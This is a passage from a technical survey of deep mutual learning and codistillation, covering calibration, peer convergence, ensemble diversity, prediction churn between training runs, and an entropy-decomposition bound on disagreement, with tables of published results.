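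Tuning complicates the comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave the mimicry loss no adjustable weight, but Liu and colleagues added one for their CIFAR-100 comparison and chose its value on the validation images. This was fair to DML, which might have done worse without a tuned weight, but it meant that DML used held-out data, which it is not supposed to need. Testing each candidate weight also requires training both networks again, whereas testing a candidate temperature takes almost no time.

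The weight can greatly affect calibration. Liu and colleagues varied it in their own method, in which the second network learns from the first but not from the labels. On CIFAR-100, their tuned ResNet34 had an ECE of 0.65%, but the ECE was between 2% and 4% at the lowest and highest weights they tried (0.4 and 1.2). Accuracy stayed within three percentage points. If plain DML is as sensitive, a weight chosen for accuracy could easily leave the network poorly calibrated.

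### Bayesian networks in mutual learning

*Model and Feature Diversity for Bayesian Neural Networks in Mutual Learning* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides a second set of measurements, for Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. In this paper, each distribution is a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. Pham and colleagues drew one set of weights at each training step. To make a prediction, they drew 50 sets and averaged the resulting probabilities. Even a single network's prediction is therefore an average over 50 sets of weights, although all 50 come from the same trained distribution.

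Each network's loss had a label term, a term that kept the weight distributions close to a chosen starting assumption, and the mimicry loss. On the two CIFAR datasets, the researchers softened both peers' predictions with a temperature of 3 before comparing them. This temperature is part of the training loss, separate from temperature scaling.

One of the two peers started from random means, while the other took its means from an ordinary network already trained on the same dataset. Pham and colleagues found that this worked better than starting both in the same way. The experiment therefore mixes DML with distillation from a trained teacher, at least in the early stages.

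They compared networks trained alone, pairs trained with plain DML, and pairs trained with DML plus two extra loss terms that encouraged diversity. One term pushed apart the peers' weight distributions, and the other their internal features. Each cell in the table lists the results for training alone, DML, and DML with the diversity terms, in that order, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Starting means | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) |
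|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | Random | 63.18 / 67.27 / 68.32 | 1.447 / 1.174 / 1.101 | 11.9 / 5.7 / 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | Pretrained | 67.62 / 69.61 / 70.45 | 1.438 / 1.073 / 1.043 | 15.2 / 4.7 / 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet32 | Random | 65.20 / 68.59 / 70.53 | 1.530 / 1.169 / 1.029 | 15.0 / 8.7 / 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet32 | Pretrained | 69.76 / 71.45 / 72.14 | 1.542 / 1.012 / 0.975 | 17.3 / 6.4 / 4.0 |
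| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | Random | 66.60 / 70.44 / 71.90 | 1.853 / 1.117 / 1.024 | 20.4 / 9.2 / 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | Pretrained | 71.94 / 73.79 / 74.20 | 1.764 / 0.997 / 0.954 | 18.9 / 8.5 / 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | Random | 89.93 / 91.09 / 92.03 | 0.445 / 0.295 / 0.256 | 6.6 / 4.0 / 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | Pretrained | 92.47 / 92.67 / 92.89 | 0.383 / 0.232 / 0.228 | 5.5 / 3.1 / 2.5 |
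| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | Random | 91.64 / 92.47 / 92.58 | 0.488 / 0.311 / 0.295 | 6.4 / 5.7 / 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | Pretrained | 93.33 / 93.50 / 93.91 | 0.431 / 0.243 / 0.237 | 5.4 / 4.1 / 3.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | Random | 64.30 / 66.88 / 67.36 | 1.505 / 1.357 / 1.343 | 13.4 / 13.4 / 13.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | Pretrained | 66.95 / 67.65 / 68.16 | 1.389 / 1.335 / 1.311 | 13.2 / 13.0 / 12.9 |

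DML improved accuracy and NLL in every row. It also lowered ECE in all ten CIFAR rows, often by more than half on CIFAR-100. Adding the diversity terms improved all three measures further. Pham and colleagues tested the two terms separately only for accuracy, so it is unclear which one helped calibration.

The effect of a peer is clearest in the networks with pretrained means. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet20 that started from a trained network had an ECE of 15.2% when it continued training alone, and 4.7% when it trained with a peer that had started from random means. The less advanced peer probably limited the pretrained network's confidence, as we would expect from the gradients derived earlier.

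The improvement is partly due to how badly calibrated the Bayesian networks were when trained alone. Ordinary networks in the same study had ECEs on CIFAR-100 of 6.5% for ResNet20, 8.0% for ResNet32 and 15.3% for ResNet56. The randomly initialized Bayesian networks with DML had 5.7%, 8.7% and 9.2%, so only the ResNet56 was clearly better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart. Those with pretrained means had 4.7%, 6.4% and 8.5%, lower than the ordinary networks at every size. Pham and colleagues did not test ordinary networks with DML or apply temperature scaling to any network.

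On ImageNet, DML barely changed the ECE, although the NLL of the randomly started network fell from 1.505 to 1.357. The drop in NLL must have come mainly from better accuracy, or from better separation of easy and hard images. Pham and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in the mimicry loss on ImageNet and trained for 45 epochs instead of 300. Either difference might explain why calibration did not improve, but their effects cannot be separated from that of the dataset in this experiment.

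They also checked whether the networks' uncertainty identified likely mistakes. They ranked the CIFAR-100 test images by how much the predictions from the sampled weights disagreed, and measured accuracy on the most certain ones. On the most certain 80% of images, the randomly initialized ResNet32 scored 74.34% when trained alone and 77.43% with DML. This 3.1-point gain is slightly smaller than the 3.4-point gain on all the images, so it does not show that DML made uncertainty a better indicator of mistakes. On the most certain 40%, the same network improved from 92.75% to 94.83%, but the pretrained one hardly changed (95.38% to 95.43%).

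### When softer predictions help

The DML loss doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so it softens predictions by the right amount only through luck or tuning. Suppose a network is 90% confident on average and right 80% of the time. If DML lowers its confidence to 82% and raises its accuracy to 81%, the gap shrinks from ten points to one. If a more uncertain peer instead lowers the network's confidence to 70% while accuracy still rises to 81%, the network is underconfident by eleven points and worse calibrated than before.

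Liu and colleagues' method overshot in this way when they replaced the ResNet18 with a simple network that had only two hidden layers. ResNet34's ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.68% to 8.00%, far above the 2.26% for training on labels alone. Its accuracy was 94.35% and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 5.65 points of the ECE. At least 2.35 points must therefore have come from underconfidence. Most likely, the weak network had low confidence on most images and lowered the stronger network's confidence too. In plain DML, the weak network would also learn from the labels, which should make it more confident and overshooting less likely.

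Overshooting would also explain why ECE rose at both ends of the range when Liu and colleagues varied the mimicry weight. A low weight may have left the network overconfident, and a high one may have made it underconfident. ECE alone cannot confirm this, since it measures the size of the error but not its direction.

Amara and colleagues suspected that the forward KL divergence in DML tends to make the smaller network too uncertain. They trained it with both forward and reverse KL, and gave reverse KL more weight on examples where the smaller network's entropy was higher than the larger network's. For a ResNet20 trained with a WRN-16-6 on CIFAR-100, this reduced the ECE from 4.79% with plain DML to 2.40%. They also changed the larger network's loss, so the result does not prove that excess uncertainty was the problem. For a different pair of networks, adjusting the weights for each example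 gave an ECE of 3.15%, compared with 4.61% with equal weights throughout. This suggests that different examples need different amounts of softening.

All these measurements come from ResNets, which are usually overconfident when trained on labels alone. Softening predictions would worsen calibration in the newer, underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, unless their accuracy also fell. Temperature scaling can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence, because a temperature below 1 sharpens predictions.

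Peers can also fail to soften each other's predictions. Suppose all the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow, and both networks learn to treat snow as strong evidence of a wolf. They agree on every training picture of a wolf, so the mimicry loss is close to zero and does nothing to reduce their confidence. The labels do not help either, because all of those pictures do show wolves. Both networks may then predict "wolf" with 95% confidence when given a picture of a husky in snow.

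*Endo-SemiS* (2025) describes a similar risk in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. It trains two networks on endoscope video, some of it unlabelled, and warns that a consistently wrong network can bias its peer and spread its errors. It uses mutual learning to make the networks' predictions more stable, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee correct predictions on unlabelled images. The networks' confident predictions serve as labels for those images, so if both networks are confident in the same mistake, they train on it.

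### Calibration in other studies of mutual learning

Some papers report good calibration for methods that only resemble DML. *Harmonizing Generalization and Specialization* (2025) reports ECEs below 0.5% for the segmentation of medical scans. Its method uses two teachers, so the result is weak evidence about plain DML. The figure is also hard to compare with ECEs for whole-image classification, because scans often consist mostly of background, and a network can classify nearly all of it confidently and correctly.

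Some papers use "calibration" differently. In *Self-calibrated mutual learning for fine-grained image recognition*, which deals with classes that look very similar, "self-calibration" means discouraging overconfidence during training so that the network represents images of the same class more similarly. The improvement it reports is in accuracy. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which also depends on accuracy, and applies it to the averaged prediction of five networks trained together.

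## Do the networks become too alike?

Mutual learning rewards peers for making the same predictions, so a cohort can lose the variety that makes several networks more useful than one. Two peers that make identical mistakes cannot correct each other, and averaging their predictions gains nothing. But agreement can also be useful, for example when retraining a model, because people usually want the new version to give the same answers as the old one except where the old one was wrong.

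### Measuring the differences

The simplest measure of diversity is the share of test examples on which two networks' top classes differ. It ignores the rest of each prediction. The two peers from the earlier example, with predictions of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), agree completely by this measure, although one is much less certain. If one network gives two classes 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, the networks count as disagreeing, although their predictions are almost identical.

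Distances between whole distributions avoid this problem. For the two peers above, the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.40, the Euclidean distance is 0.25, and the KL divergences in the two directions add up to 0.29. Fang and colleagues average the peers' squared distances from the cohort's mean prediction, which gives 0.015 here.

For an ensemble, it also matters whether the networks make the same errors. Suppose two networks each misclassify 20 of 100 test images. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 20 images, they never disagree, and neither can correct the other. If their errors fall on different images, they disagree on 40. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, so 40 is the maximum. Both networks are 80% accurate in either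 case, so accuracy alone does not show how diverse they are.

Networks that agree on every training image can still disagree on new ones, because the training labels don't determine the answers for new images. Zhang and colleagues report that their networks typically reached 100% training accuracy, with or without DML, so any two that did gave the same top class for every training image. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times. Every run was about 91.7% accurate, but two runs disagreed on 8.0% of the test images on average. Using the same starting weights each time reduced this to 5.7%, while using only the same order of training data left it at 7.9%. With both fixed, the runs were identical on CPUs, but they still disagreed on 3.7% of the images on GPUs, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable.

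The mimicry loss constrains the networks more than the labels do because it covers every class, but it normally applies only to the training images, and the networks may not match closely even on those. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that students often predict quite differently from a fixed teacher even when they have the capacity to copy it perfectly. They identify optimisation difficulties as a key reason, and peers probably face similar ones.

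### Do peers converge during training?

Zhang and colleagues assumed that peers trained with DML would predict similar class probabilities. They mainly wanted a single accurate network, which does not need to differ from its peers after training. They found that the cohort still made a good ensemble.

"Deep Mutual Learning" also examines whether the peers' internal features become alike. It uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map, to compare two MobileNets on Market-1501. The two networks' maps looked different both with and without DML. This is weak evidence of diversity, since two networks can store the same information in different arrangements, and the maps do not measure how much the networks' predictions differ.

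In a second, more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a loss that made the two networks' features more similar. The mAP score fell from 54.71 to 51.01, close to the 50.15 of a network trained alone. They concluded that peers need different features to teach each other. The extra loss could have lowered the score for another reason, such as being too strong, but the result suggests that DML works better when it matches only the predictions.

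*Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2019) measures diversity throughout training as the average Euclidean distance between the predictions of each pair of peers. On CIFAR-100, this distance was very small at first, presumably because untrained networks give every class a similar probability, and rose rapidly after a few steps as the networks began to learn. In ONE, the branched method of Lan and colleagues, and in a similar method called CL-ILR, it then dropped quickly, and rose again more slowly after the learning rate was cut at epoch 150. Branches trained without distillation stayed further apart throughout.

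These measurements cover branches that share their lower layers and learn from a common target. Separate DML peers share no layers, so they may converge less. Chen and colleagues offer one indirect sign that separate peers converge too. In their experiments, DML lowered ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 from 24.12% to 22.50%, but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 5.46% to 5.68%. They suggest that peers become alike sooner on an easier dataset. That is plausible, because networks that are confident and correct make similar predictions, but CIFAR-10 also leaves less room for improvement.

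Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much peers can disagree when they exchange predictions over a network. The limit does not shrink to zero at a fixed learning rate, so the theorem does not guarantee that the peers will ever agree completely. Real peers could still disagree much less than the limit allows.

Networks might become alike faster in larger cohorts. Anil and colleagues suspected that if every peer learns from every other, the networks may become too similar too quickly. That would fit with what Sodhani and colleagues found on ImageNet, where four peers did no better than two. When Sodhani and colleagues also halved the number of updates per network in going from two peers to four, accuracy became much worse, so the additional peers did not make up for the shorter training.

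### Collapse in networks with shared layers

In *Decoupled Knowledge with Ensemble Learning for Online Distillation*, Shao and Chen (2023) describe an extreme case of convergence. They studied Wu and Gong's peer collaborative learning method, in which several branches share their lower layers and learn from a running average of their own weights. Training occasionally collapsed, for example with VGG-16, an older type of image network, on CIFAR-10. They found that every weight and logit in the collapsed networks was zero.

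Shao and Chen explain the collapse as a sequence of steps:

1. The shared layers make the branches' predictions very similar to their targets.
2. The distillation loss becomes very small.
3. The logits shrink, which makes the label loss small as well.
4. Weight decay is then the main influence on training, and it shrinks all the weights towards zero.

The third step cannot be right as stated. If all ten logits are zero, each class has a probability of 0.1, and the label loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$, the same as for random guessing. But a high loss changes the weights only if its gradient is nonzero. The gradient for a weight in the last layer is proportional to the activation feeding into it, which is zero in a collapsed network. The gradient for a lower layer passes back through the weights above it, which are also zero. The label loss therefore stays high without changing the weights, and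 the distillation loss is zero because all the branches give the same prediction. This explains why a collapsed network cannot recover, but not how it collapses.

The analysis does not show that separate DML peers are at the same risk. If two independent networks agree on the training images, the mimicry loss nearly vanishes, but each network still gets the ordinary gradient from its labels and so trains much as it would alone. Shao and Chen's remedy was to give the averaged teacher separate lower layers.

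### Accuracy of the ensemble

Averaging helps only to the extent that the networks differ, and for squared error the relationship is exact. If $N$ networks predict $p_1, \dots, p_N$, their average is $\bar{p}$, and $y$ is the one-hot label, then

$$\|\bar{p} - y\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|p_i - y\|^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|p_i - \bar{p}\|^2$$

The left side is the ensemble's Brier score on one example, before dividing by the number of classes. The first term on the right is the networks' average score, and the second is the diversity measure that Fang and colleagues use. For the two peers above, with the first class correct, this gives 0.0784 − 0.0152 = 0.0632. DML usually lowers both terms. Because the second is subtracted, the ensemble improves only if the first falls by more than the second.

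Chen and colleagues measured the result on CIFAR-10 with DML cohorts of four separate networks. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | One network, trained alone | Ensemble, trained independently | One DML peer | DML ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40-12 | 6.87 | 5.54 | 6.50 | 5.83 |
| ResNet-32 | 6.34 | 5.15 | 6.18 | 6.41 |
| VGG-16 | 6.12 | 5.14 | 5.94 | 4.99 |
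| ResNet-110 | 5.46 | 4.39 | 5.68 | 4.82 |
| WRN-20-8 | 5.27 | 4.76 | 5.04 | 5.00 |

DML improved the individual network in four of the five architectures but made the ensemble worse in four. For every architecture, averaging reduced the error less for DML networks than for independent ones. With WRN-20-8, it reduced the error by 0.51 points for independent networks and 0.04 for DML networks. The ResNet-32 DML ensemble made more errors than its average member, which is possible but unusual and may be a mistake in the table. In the other three architectures where DML made the ensemble worse, it raised the error by 0.24 to 0.43 points.

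Branched networks on CIFAR-100 show the same trade-off. For ResNet-32, branches trained without distillation had an average error of 27.84%, and their ensemble had an error of 23.74%. ONE lowered the average branch error to 26.50% but raised the ensemble error to 24.90%. For ResNet-110, the individual improvement and the loss of diversity nearly cancelled out, with ensemble errors of 20.18% without distillation and 20.14% with ONE.

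In the original Market-1501 experiment, by contrast, DML ensembles scored higher than ensembles of independently trained networks. Zhang and colleagues trained cohorts of up to five MobileNets and reported this result only as a graph. One likely reason for the difference is that they concatenated the networks' internal features and used the combined features to search for matching pictures, instead of averaging class probabilities. DML makes the networks' probabilities more similar but doesn't require their features to match, so this kind of ensemble may stay more diverse. Another possible reason is that DML improved individual networks much more on Market-1501 than on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that a DML cohort can make a better ensemble, but not that averaging the peers' probabilities would work as well.

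### Churn between training runs

Churn is the disagreement between two separate training runs of the same model. Replacing a model with a retrained copy can change many individual answers even when overall accuracy stays the same. In medicine, a patient's predicted diagnosis could change just because of random choices made in training. On ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ResNet-50s that were all about 76% accurate but disagreed with one another on 15.2% of the test images.

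Anil and colleagues tested whether codistillation reduces churn on the Criteo dataset, which has about 43 million records of online adverts and whether people clicked on them. Each prediction is the probability of a click, so they measured churn as the average absolute difference between the probabilities from two training runs. They repeated each experiment five times, and the ± figures are half the range.

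| Model | Validation log loss | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.4480 ± 0.001 | 0.029 ± 0.001 |
| Ensemble of two | 0.4461 ± 0.0002 | 0.022 ± 0.002 |
| One network from a codistilled pair | 0.4458 ± 0.002 | 0.019 ± 0.002 |

Codistillation reduced the difference between runs by about a third. The codistilled network appears slightly more stable than the ensemble, but the ranges overlap, so the two could be equally stable. Codistillation is more practical than an ensemble because only one network has to run after training.

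### Agreement within a run and between runs

The codistillation loss acts on two peers in the same run, while churn measures disagreement between networks from different runs, which never exchange predictions. Agreement within a run therefore does not guarantee agreement between runs. If peer 2 copied peer 1, the two would agree perfectly, but churn would not fall, because their predictions would depend on peer 1's random start as much as if peer 1 had trained alone.

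The difference between runs should fall if both peers move towards a compromise. Suppose each network, trained alone, predicts a common value plus a random deviation, and two peers settle halfway between the predictions they would have made alone. Their shared deviation is then the average of two independent ones, which is typically smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. On Criteo, this would reduce the difference between runs from 0.029 to about 0.021. The measured values of 0.022 for the ensemble and 0.019 for codistillation are close to that, so codistillation seems to make a single network behave much like an average of two.

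Bhojanapalli and colleagues justify codistillation with a different argument. They define a network's confidence as the gap between its two largest probabilities, and prove that two networks can choose different classes only if the L1 distance between their predictions exceeds the smaller of their two gaps. For the peers in the earlier example, the gaps are 0.82 and 0.50 and the distance is 0.40, so they must choose the same class. Making predictions more confident or closer together can therefore reduce churn. Reducing the KL divergence brings them closer, because the L1 distance is never more than $\sqrt{2 D_{KL}}$.

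This proof applies to any two networks, but the training loss reduces the distance only between peers in the same run. Whether separate runs also become closer has to be tested by experiment.

### Results with symmetric KL

Bhojanapalli and colleagues changed codistillation in three ways. They added the KL divergences in both directions, updated the two networks jointly on this shared loss, and increased its weight gradually from the start of training. They wanted to keep the networks from drifting far apart before the loss took effect, whereas Anil and colleagues had delayed the loss to keep the networks different for longer.

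They then measured churn for one peer from each of ten independent runs. The table gives percentages. "Alone" means ordinary training, and "pair" means one network from a codistilled pair. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and iNaturalist contains photos of plants and animals.

| Dataset | Churn, alone | Churn, pair | Churn, ensemble of two | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, pair | Accuracy, ensemble of two |
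|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.72 | 4.29 | 4.02 | 93.97 | 94.63 | 94.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.77 | 17.70 | 20.23 | 73.26 | 76.58 | 76.28 |
| ImageNet | 15.22 | 11.45 | 11.13 | 76.00 | 76.74 | 77.24 |
| iNaturalist | 26.99 | 21.73 | – | 60.97 | 61.59 | – |
| SVHN | 14.30 | 8.49 | – | 87.16 | 89.61 | – |

Churn fell by between 19% and 41%, far more than the variation between runs. These figures use the loss weight that gave the lowest churn, so they slightly overstate the benefit. Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement. On ImageNet, the error rate fell by 3% of its original value, while churn fell by 25%. The older form of codistillation, with cross-entropy and separate updates, did almost as well on ImageNet, with churn of 11.62%, but hardly helped on iNaturalist, where churn was 26.89%.

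Codistillation lowered churn partly by making two runs give the same wrong answer more often. The paper's separate churn figures for correctly and incorrectly classified images imply that the share of all images on which this happened rose from about 13.3% to 15.7% on ImageNet and from 8.4% to 12.7% on CIFAR-100, even though the networks became more accurate. This consistency helps someone replacing a model, but it makes agreement between two runs weaker evidence that their answer is right.

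The choice of loss also affected calibration. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported ECE in 2021, a year before Amara and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of calibration in online distillation. Symmetric KL lowered ECE from 15.23% to 11.39% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.71% to 2.44% on ImageNet, but made little difference on CIFAR-10 (4.04% to 3.88%). The older cross-entropy loss raised ECE slightly on CIFAR-100, to 15.86%, and more than tripled it on ImageNet, to 11.97%. Codistillation can therefore worsen a network's calibration even while making its predictions more stable.

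Making predictions more confident, the other way to reduce churn, also worsened calibration. A penalty on high entropy reduced churn on ImageNet only from 15.22% to 14.92%, but raised ECE from 3.71% to 6.17%.

### When the training data change

People often retrain a model because they have new data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) studied this in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. They trained small networks on nine chemistry datasets, drawing a new random sample of the training examples for each run. Two runs differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples.

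Ordinary deep ensembles did not reliably reduce this churn. Their members were all trained on the same sample, so averaging their predictions removed the effect of random starting weights but not that of the sample. Prastalo and Jablonka instead trained pairs of networks on two different samples, with a symmetric KL loss between the networks' predictions, and averaged those predictions. On BACE, a dataset of molecules and their biological activity, churn fell from 16.1% to 5.7%.

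Some of that improvement comes from averaging two networks that saw different samples, so the researchers also trained such pairs without the KL loss, using the same amount of computation. Adding the loss reduced churn by a further 45% on the median dataset, so training the networks to agree had a benefit beyond averaging. They chose the strength of the loss on BACE, where they allowed accuracy to fall by up to two points, and used the same strength on the other datasets.

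## What happens to the uncertainty of the averaged prediction?

Averaging the predictions of several networks, as Prastalo and Jablonka did with their pairs, usually makes them more accurate and less confident. Overconfident networks benefit from both changes. If the networks are well calibrated, their average tends to be underconfident.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

The confidence of an averaged prediction can never exceed the mean confidence of its members. Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Their confidences are 0.6 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.65, but the average prediction is (0.45, 0.55), with a confidence of 0.55. The confidence is lower than the mean because the average's top class is the second, to which the first network gives only 0.4. When all the members have the same top class, the confidence of the average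 equals their mean confidence. The peers from the earlier example, with predictions of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), both rank the first class highest, so their average, (0.80, 0.14, 0.06), has a confidence equal to the mean of theirs.

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that, because of this limit, the average of calibrated networks is underconfident whenever it is more accurate than they are. Suppose several networks are each right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%. If their averaged prediction is right 84% of the time, its confidence is still at most 80%, so it is underconfident by at least four points. If averaging does not improve accuracy, the averaged prediction can be calibrated, but there is little reason to use it.

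Wu and Gales also built an artificial ensemble of ten perfectly calibrated members. They generated a million examples, each with known probabilities for four classes. Each member pairs the examples at random and gives both examples in a pair the average of their true probabilities. These predictions are correct on average over the examples that receive them, so every member is calibrated. But the members pair any given example with different partners, so their averaged prediction is half the example's true distribution and half the mean of its partners' distributions. That mean is close to uniform, so a class with a true probability of 0.85 gets only about 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.55.

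Real networks behave similarly. Wu and Gales trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, holding out 5,000 training images for validation. The table gives percentages for one network and for the averaged prediction. The last column gives the ECE after temperature scaling is applied to the averaged prediction.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, average rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
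| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 75.31 → 80.11 | 2.09 → 9.18 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | 94.92 → 96.19 | 2.99 → 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28 | 95.52 → 96.51 | 2.62 → 0.58 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 42.12 → 49.20 | 2.86 → 11.55 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100 | 76.00 → 81.32 | 11.72 → 2.54 | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28 | 80.06 → 83.45 | 4.76 → 3.22 | 1.82 |

Averaging made every type of network more accurate, but it improved calibration only where the single network was overconfident. A single LeNet was fairly well calibrated, and averaging ten of them more than quadrupled the expected calibration error (ECE) on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the averaged prediction had an accuracy of 80.11% and an ECE of 9.18%, so if it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 70.9%. Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration.

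One weak member type can also badly worsen the average's calibration. Wu and Gales combined two types of DenseNet with the wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, giving each type equal weight, and got 83.54% accuracy and an ECE of 3.34%. When they added the LeNets, again with equal weights, accuracy hardly changed, at 83.34%, but the ECE rose to 15.51%. The LeNets' predictions were so uncertain that they lowered the average's confidence without often changing its top class. Averaging the predictions of very unequal peers in a DML cohort could have the same effect.

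### Calibrating the members or the average

If averaging lowers confidence, networks that will be averaged should stay somewhat overconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on four tasks by comparing a separate temperature fitted to each network with one shared temperature fitted to minimise the NLL of the average. The table gives ECEs in percent, with 5% of the training data held out to fit the temperatures.

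| Task | Networks | One network: unscaled / own temperature / shared temperature | Average: unscaled / own temperatures / shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 4 | 1.2 / 0.9 / 1.7 | 0.9 / 1.3 / 0.5 |
| AG News (news articles) | 8 | 3.8 / 1.6 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 4.2 / 2.1 |
| NCI1 (graphs) | 4 | 3.9 / 5.0 / 4.6 | 2.8 / 4.8 / 3.9 |
| Covertype (tabular data) | 8 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.2 |

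On CIFAR-10, giving each network its own temperature improved the networks' calibration but worsened that of their average. The shared temperature left the networks worse calibrated than before but gave the best-calibrated average. On AG News, separate temperatures more than halved the ECE of the single networks and doubled that of the average, while the shared temperature had little effect. The other two tasks don't fit the pattern. On Covertype all the errors were tiny, and on NCI1 every kind of scaling made calibration worse. NCI1 has only 3,288 training graphs, so the temperatures there came from about 164 examples, which may be too few.

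The same principle affects how long to train and how strongly to regularize. Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped training either when each network's own validation loss stopped improving or when the loss of the averaged prediction did. Under the second rule, training lasted longer and the single networks were generally worse calibrated, but the average was more accurate. Its calibration improved on three tasks and stayed about the same on NCI1. Rescaling the average afterwards brought no consistent further gain. Averaging can also offset much of the overconfidence of networks trained without weight decay. On AG News, a single such network had an ECE of 10.3%, while the average of eight had 2.9%.

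DML usually makes each network less overconfident, so the average needs less correction and could more easily end up underconfident. It also makes peers choose the same top class more often, so averaging lowers their confidence less. These effects work against each other, and one cannot tell from theory alone which is larger for a given cohort. In either case, the temperature should be fitted to the average if people will use the average.

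### Splitting the entropy of the average

Confidence depends only on the top class. Entropy covers the whole distribution, and the entropy of an average separates exactly into two parts. For $K$ networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and average $\bar{p}$,

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + J, \qquad J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The first part is the networks' mean entropy, which measures how uncertain they are individually. The second part, $J$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far the networks' predictions are from their average, and it is zero only if the predictions are all identical.

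The equation holds because $\bar{p}$ is the mean of the $p_k$. The entropy of the average is therefore the mean, over the networks, of $-\sum_c p_{k,c} \log \bar{p}_c$, where $c$ runs over the classes. Subtracting each network's own entropy, $-\sum_c p_{k,c} \log p_{k,c}$, from this term leaves its KL divergence from the average.

For the two peers in the example, the entropies are 0.375 and 0.802, with a mean of 0.588. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.623, so the disagreement is 0.034. Averaging left the mean confidence unchanged but increased the entropy, because the peers differ in confidence and in how they divide the remaining probability.

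In an ensemble of independent networks, disagreement can make up much more of the total entropy. Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured this for four wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with early stopping. Their averaged prediction had an entropy of 0.182, of which 0.086, nearly half, came from disagreement.

Researchers often call the mean entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, as when a picture is too blurred for anyone to identify. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. The equation holds for any set of predictions, whatever its two parts are called. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which is about recognising inputs unlike the training data, uses the same decomposition but calls the disagreement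 diversity and avoids the terms aleatoric and epistemic.

### How the DML loss limits disagreement

Tchokponhoue and colleagues proved in 2026 that the mimicry losses of a cohort set an upper limit on its disagreement. Let $L_{\text{DML}}$ be the sum of all the peers' mimicry losses on one example:

$$L_{\text{DML}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{l \neq k} D_{KL}(p_l \,\|\, p_k)$$

The proof takes three steps:

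1. The function $-\log$ is convex, which means that minus the log of an average is never more than the average of the minus logs. A network's divergence from the average prediction is therefore at most the mean of its divergences from the individual networks: $D_{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar{p}) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_l D_{KL}(p_k \,\|\, p_l)$.
2. Averaging this over all the networks gives $J \le \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \sum_l D_{KL}(p_k \,\|\, p_l)$. The terms with $k = l$ are zero.
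3. The remaining terms include each pair of different networks once in each direction. The mimicry losses contain the same terms, each divided by $K-1$, so the double sum equals $(K-1)L_{\text{DML}}$.

The result is

$$J \le \frac{K-1}{K^2} \, L_{\text{DML}}$$

The two peers in the example have mimicry losses of 0.168 and 0.121, which add up to 0.289. With $K = 2$, the factor is 1/4, so the limit is 0.072. The actual disagreement is 0.034, a little less than half the limit.

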